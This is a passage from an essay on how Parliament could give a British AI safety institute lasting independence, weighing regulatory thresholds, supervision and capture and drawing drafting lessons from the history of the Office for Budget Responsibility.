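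Ball would regulate companies instead of models. The law would then cover everything a leading developer built, including models it used only internally, and nobody would have to decide when a series of small updates had become a new model. This approach would probably last longer than a computing threshold, but a law aimed at today's large developers could miss a small one that found a much cheaper method.

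A mandate fixed in law can also become outdated. In 2025 British ministers gave AISI a team on criminal misuse without asking Parliament. If a 2023 act had listed the institute's subjects and omitted criminal misuse, the team might have had to wait for an amendment.

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a research post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Peter Wills proposes a way to legislate with less guesswork in advance. He would copy bank supervision, in which officials can read a bank's internal documents, interview its staff and use their judgement about when to step in. The law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a computing threshold, unless the developer accepted supervision. At first, supervisors would mostly gather information and spread good safety practices between companies. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release,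 require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

This plan still needs a threshold, but a mistake in setting it would matter less. A developer caught by a threshold that was too low would have to answer questions and file reports, but would not automatically face a ban.

The discretion that makes supervision flexible is also its weakness. Tucker calls bank supervision a "trust us" regime, because supervisors say they can't publish a bank's condition, so legislators can't judge their work until the bank fails. AI supervisors would hold company secrets and information useful to attackers, so they would be at least as reluctant to publish. Wills accepts that discretion can lead to arbitrary decisions. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer article behind his post, recommends supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work, and argues that frontier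 AI is such a case.

Voters can check what officials do against a precise law, but such a law goes out of date quickly. A broad law lasts longer but gives voters little idea of what officials will do. Legislators could draft some powers broadly and others precisely. A broad power to inspect does limited damage if officials misuse it, as long as they keep the information secure. Misusing a power to stop releases does much more damage, so that power needs a narrow purpose and a published standard, even if Parliament has to update them often.

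Waiting until the technology settles is also risky. In an emergency, officials without suitable powers will use whatever powers they have. The American government used export controls against Anthropic and made an informal request to OpenAI, neither of which required an independent assessment. When developers withheld models from AISI in September 2026, Britain had no legal right to access them. If legislators wait for an accident, passing a law will take more time, and two years is long enough for the sixteenfold change calculated above.

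A bad threshold would probably last longer in an American statute than in a British one, because a British government with a majority can soon amend the law. Britain therefore risks less by legislating early, but for the same reason its law would protect an AI body less.

### Would independence leave the companies in charge?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator starts to serve the interests of the firms it oversees. It doesn't require bribery. Ball describes how it can grow out of ordinary contact in technical fields, where officials find it hard not to defer to companies that know more. Wills thinks the risk is greatest when those companies can pay much higher salaries, as AI developers can.

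Protecting officials from ministers could make this worse, because a minister who hears from worried voters may push a regulator to be tougher. But companies also lobby ministers. Amazon's chief executive took the fault in Anthropic's models to the Treasury Secretary, and governments that want investment have reasons to please developers. Independence stops companies from influencing the regulator through ministers, which makes lobbying its officials directly more valuable. Whether it increases capture overall depends on whether officials or politicians resist companies better, and nobody has the evidence to say which do in AI.

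Ball also worries that doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies might press a central regulator to slow down products that compete with them, for instance by requiring a licensed professional to review an AI system's answers. A single regulator would give them all one place to apply pressure.

He proposes to end the regulator's monopoly. The government would authorise several private bodies, and developers could choose whether to join one. Each body would check that its members met a heightened standard of care. In return, the law would protect members, but not other developers, from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) when users misused their models.

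Ball expects private bodies to adopt new technology faster than government and raise money more easily. He cites the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that enforces export controls on AI chips, as a warning about public funding. It has lacked money and modern computers, although both parties in Congress have often supported its work. He also thinks companies would share more secrets with a neutral private body than with a regulator that might use them in a prosecution.

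The bodies in Ball's proposal, like the licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, might compete by being lenient or come under pressure from the officials who authorise them. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. People harmed by a misused model would also lose some of their right to sue, because the proposal offers developers this protection in return for their cooperation.

In April 2026, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, Ball argued in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that a licensing agency would concentrate too much power. He supported private verifiers, but also wanted national transparency rules and federal money for CAISI to test models for national security risks. Someone would still have to decide how to protect the independence of CAISI's testers.

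British law contains a rule against capture that a drafter could copy. For two years after leaving office, the Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits government spending, may not work for a body subject to the office's audits, take a Crown appointment or provide services to the Crown. This gives the Comptroller less reason to please a future employer or the government. The same rule would be reasonable for the head of an AI institute, especially with pay during the gap, but applying it to every engineer would be a mistake, since many would refuse to join if they could not go back to the industry.

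### The Office for Budget Responsibility

Britain has already set up one independent adviser in stages. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the official forecasts of the economy and the public finances, and judges whether the government is likely to meet its own borrowing rules. Like AISI, it can embarrass ministers but can't overrule them.

The Chancellor, George Osborne, set up the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) on 17 May 2010 without legislation. It had three members and a secretariat of eight, according to the Treasury Committee's *Office for Budget Responsibility*. Lord Myners, a former Labour minister, told the Lords that July that the OBR was based in the Treasury, borrowed its staff from the department and left press inquiries to it. The OBR's chair, Sir Alan Budd, reported to the official whose forecasts he was supposed to review (Parallel Parliament's *Office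 for Budget Responsibility Debate* (2010)).

By then the OBR had released employment figures just before a difficult session of Prime Minister's Questions, at a time that suited the government. Budd denied being pressed to change the numbers or publish early, as Williams (2010) reported in *Outgoing OBR chair denies political interference*. The National Audit Office concluded that the OBR had reached its main assumptions independently. But the Treasury Committee's chair, Andrew Tyrie, said the episode had done "quite a bit of damage" to the OBR's reputation, according to O'Grady (2010) in *Independence of OBR called into question*. Ministers learned from the interim period that honest work was not enough while the OBR appeared to belong to the department it was checking. AISI, also part of a government department, could face the same suspicion over any finding that suited ministers.

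The OBR worked for ten months without a law, which exposed faults that a drafter in May 2010 could easily have missed. In *Establishing the Office for Budget Responsibility* (Budd, Dicks and Parker, 2010), its first members recommended offices outside the Treasury and a role for Parliament in appointments. Osborne accepted that the chair should not be removable "at the whim of the Chancellor" (UK Parliament's *Chancellor writes to the Treasury Committee* (2010)).

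The *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* gave the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) "complete discretion" in its main work, within limits the act sets. The chair serves five years. The Chancellor needs the Treasury Committee's consent to appoint or dismiss the chair, and may dismiss the chair only on listed grounds such as misconduct. The OBR has a right to government information and must publish its reports.

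In HM Treasury's *Government response to the House of Commons Treasury Committee 4th Report* (2010), ministers explained why they had rejected several of the Treasury Committee's requests. The committee wanted the OBR to be free to study other parties' policies. Ministers feared that this would damage its impartiality, and the act forbids the OBR to consider alternatives to government policy. The Dutch forecasting bureau gained defenders in the opposition by doing such work, so the ban removed one source of political support. The committee also wanted the outside directors to have a duty to warn MPs about threats to the OBR's independence. Ministers agreed that the directors should give such warnings but preferred to rely on the directors' "personal integrity".

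In September 2022 a new Chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, bypassed the act without breaking it. The OBR gave him a draft forecast on 6 September, his first day in office, according to a decision by the ICO, the freedom of information regulator. The Ferret, a Scottish news site, quotes the OBR's offer to update that draft in time for his planned announcement. Kwarteng did not ask for the update. On 23 September he announced large tax cuts without a published forecast of their effect on borrowing.

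The act required two forecasts a year but not one for each major announcement. Kwarteng explained in a letter to the Treasury Committee that one forecast in October and another in the spring would meet the legal duty (HM Treasury, 2022, *Growth Plan and OBR Forecast*). The draft stayed private until July 2023, when the OBR released it after a ruling by the Information Commissioner (Hughes, 2023, *FOI Information on preparatory work for the mini budget*).

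Investors punished the government long before any court or committee could have. They sold British government bonds, the Bank of England had to step in, and Kwarteng lost his job three weeks after his announcement. The missing forecast was only part of the cause, since investors also disliked the tax cuts and pension funds had to sell bonds quickly. An AI institute can't expect investors to defend it in this way, so its law would need to close this gap from the start.

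The *Budget Responsibility Act 2024* closed this gap for the OBR. Before announcing a large measure, the Treasury must now ask for a forecast that takes it into account. If the Treasury doesn't ask, the OBR must tell the Treasury Committee and prepare its own report on the cost as soon as it reasonably can. Full Fact's *Have changes to the role of the OBR been set out* gives the present threshold for a large measure as 1% of GDP in any financial year. Temporary measures in response to an emergency are exempt. The act received royal assent about two months after Labour won the 2024 election and took effect that October, just over two years after the bypass.

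Events since then have exposed two further gaps. The OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned on 1 December 2025 after the OBR accidentally published its Budget forecast early. Rachel Reeves, the Chancellor, had a difficult relationship with him, and Gemma Tetlow of the Institute for Government warned in *A strong OBR is in everyone's interests* against choosing a more compliant successor. The Treasury Committee's veto made that harder, but there was no deadline for appointing one. The Treasury began its search only on 20 February (Markson, 2026, *HMT launches search for next OBR chair*). The committee approved the economist Jonathan Haskel on 16 July (Angeloni, 2026, *Ex-MPC member Jonathan Haskel approved as OBR chair*), so the OBR went more than seven months without a permanent chair.

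The government also decided that the OBR should check its borrowing rules once a year instead of twice. The International Monetary Fund had recommended the change, and the OBR still makes two forecasts. But in January 2026 the Treasury Committee pointed out in *Changes to OBR legislation* (2026) that the 2011 act still required two assessments. Ministers had a Commons majority, and within months they amended the act through that year's Finance Act and backdated the change to cover the year already under way. The statute did force them to ask Parliament openly, and one MP complained that they had removed the second check "at a stroke" (Parallel Parliament's *Charter for Budget Responsibility* (2026)).

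The OBR has also faced the democratic objection, although it has no power over taxes. Tetlow describes complaints from across the political spectrum that it forces unpleasant choices on elected ministers. She replies that a weak economy creates those choices, and that ministers write the borrowing rules that make the OBR's forecasts so important. If ministers promised to block any model that failed an AISI test, people would probably blame AISI in the same way.

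### What a drafter could copy

The OBR's law allows for rules becoming outdated by dividing them between an act and a charter. The act contains the OBR's duties. The charter, which the Treasury writes and the Commons must approve, contains the borrowing targets and the 1% threshold. Ministers must publish changes to that threshold, or to their guidance for the OBR, at least 28 days before they put the new charter to Parliament. The Treasury may not use the charter to dictate the OBR's forecasting methods.

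An AI law could follow the same pattern. The act would secure the institute's existence, access to models and right to publish. Ministers would set the tolerable risks and the thresholds in a charter, as the Commons business committee wants, and the institute would choose the tests. A minister could not quietly weaken a limit while the institute was examining a particular model. Since 28 days is a long time in a crisis, the act could let the institute extend a threshold to new kinds of model at once, subject to a Commons vote within three months, but narrowing a threshold would always need a vote first.

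Tucker would require the statute to state explicitly any power to overrule officials, and would require politicians to use that power publicly. The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of his book, explains that politicians who think officials are failing should have to object in public. The central bank override clauses already work this way. For AI, the reasons for an override may be secret, so the act could require ministers to announce the override at once, give a committee of MPs the full reasons in private, and publish them once it is safe.

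The events of 2022 show why an override clause is not enough on its own. Kwarteng never overruled the OBR, because he could avoid asking it for a forecast. An AI law could copy the 2024 remedy. If a minister restricted or cleared an important model without an assessment from the institute, the institute would have to tell a parliamentary committee and produce an assessment anyway. To do so, it would need a right of access to the model. An exemption for emergencies should expire after a few weeks, or ministers might use it for any model they wanted to clear quickly.

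The 2011 act's funding rules are a poor model. The Treasury promised the OBR a budget for several years, but the act lets the Treasury pay whatever it "considers appropriate", on conditions it sets itself. The same act protects the National Audit Office better by having it send its spending plan to a commission of MPs, which must consider the Treasury's advice but can reject it. An AI institute would need this protection more than the OBR does, because its costs could rise quickly. Parliament should therefore treat a budget for several years as a minimum and let the institute apply for more.

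Consent from a parliamentary committee also protects appointments less than it appears to, since a government with a large majority usually has a majority on the committees too. The auditor's appointment is safer because the Prime Minister needs the agreement of the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, who under Commons rules comes from the opposition. Giving one opposition MP a veto could cause deadlock, so the act would need a deadline and a named deputy to serve until the post is filled. The act could also follow Tucker and give decisions to a committee whose members have equal votes and staggered terms, so that one appointment could not change the institute's direction.

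Cross-party consent to appointments does little to prevent capture, because both parties may admire the same candidate from an AI company. Public records of meetings with developers, and of the changes developers request to draft reports, would help more. Neither measure would close the gap in knowledge between the body and the developers. The Treasury Committee remarked in 2010 that nobody could legislate for the quality of the OBR's people, and an AI institute will depend even more on whether good engineers want to work there.

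A review date is the most direct protection against a law becoming outdated. In 2010 the Treasury Committee asked for outside experts to review all of the OBR's arrangements within five years, including whether it should belong to Parliament. Ministers replied that ordinary guidance on public bodies already covered this. The act requires a review every five years, but only of the OBR's reports, and the OBR's outside directors choose the reviewer.

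For AI, five years between reviews is probably too long, and two or three would be more sensible. The reviewers should examine the institute's mandate and thresholds as well as the quality of its work, and ministers should have to reply by a fixed date. The institute's powers should continue unless Parliament votes to change them. If they expired automatically, a government that wanted to get rid of the institute would only have to wait, and developers would have a reason to delay their most contentious releases until the powers lapsed.
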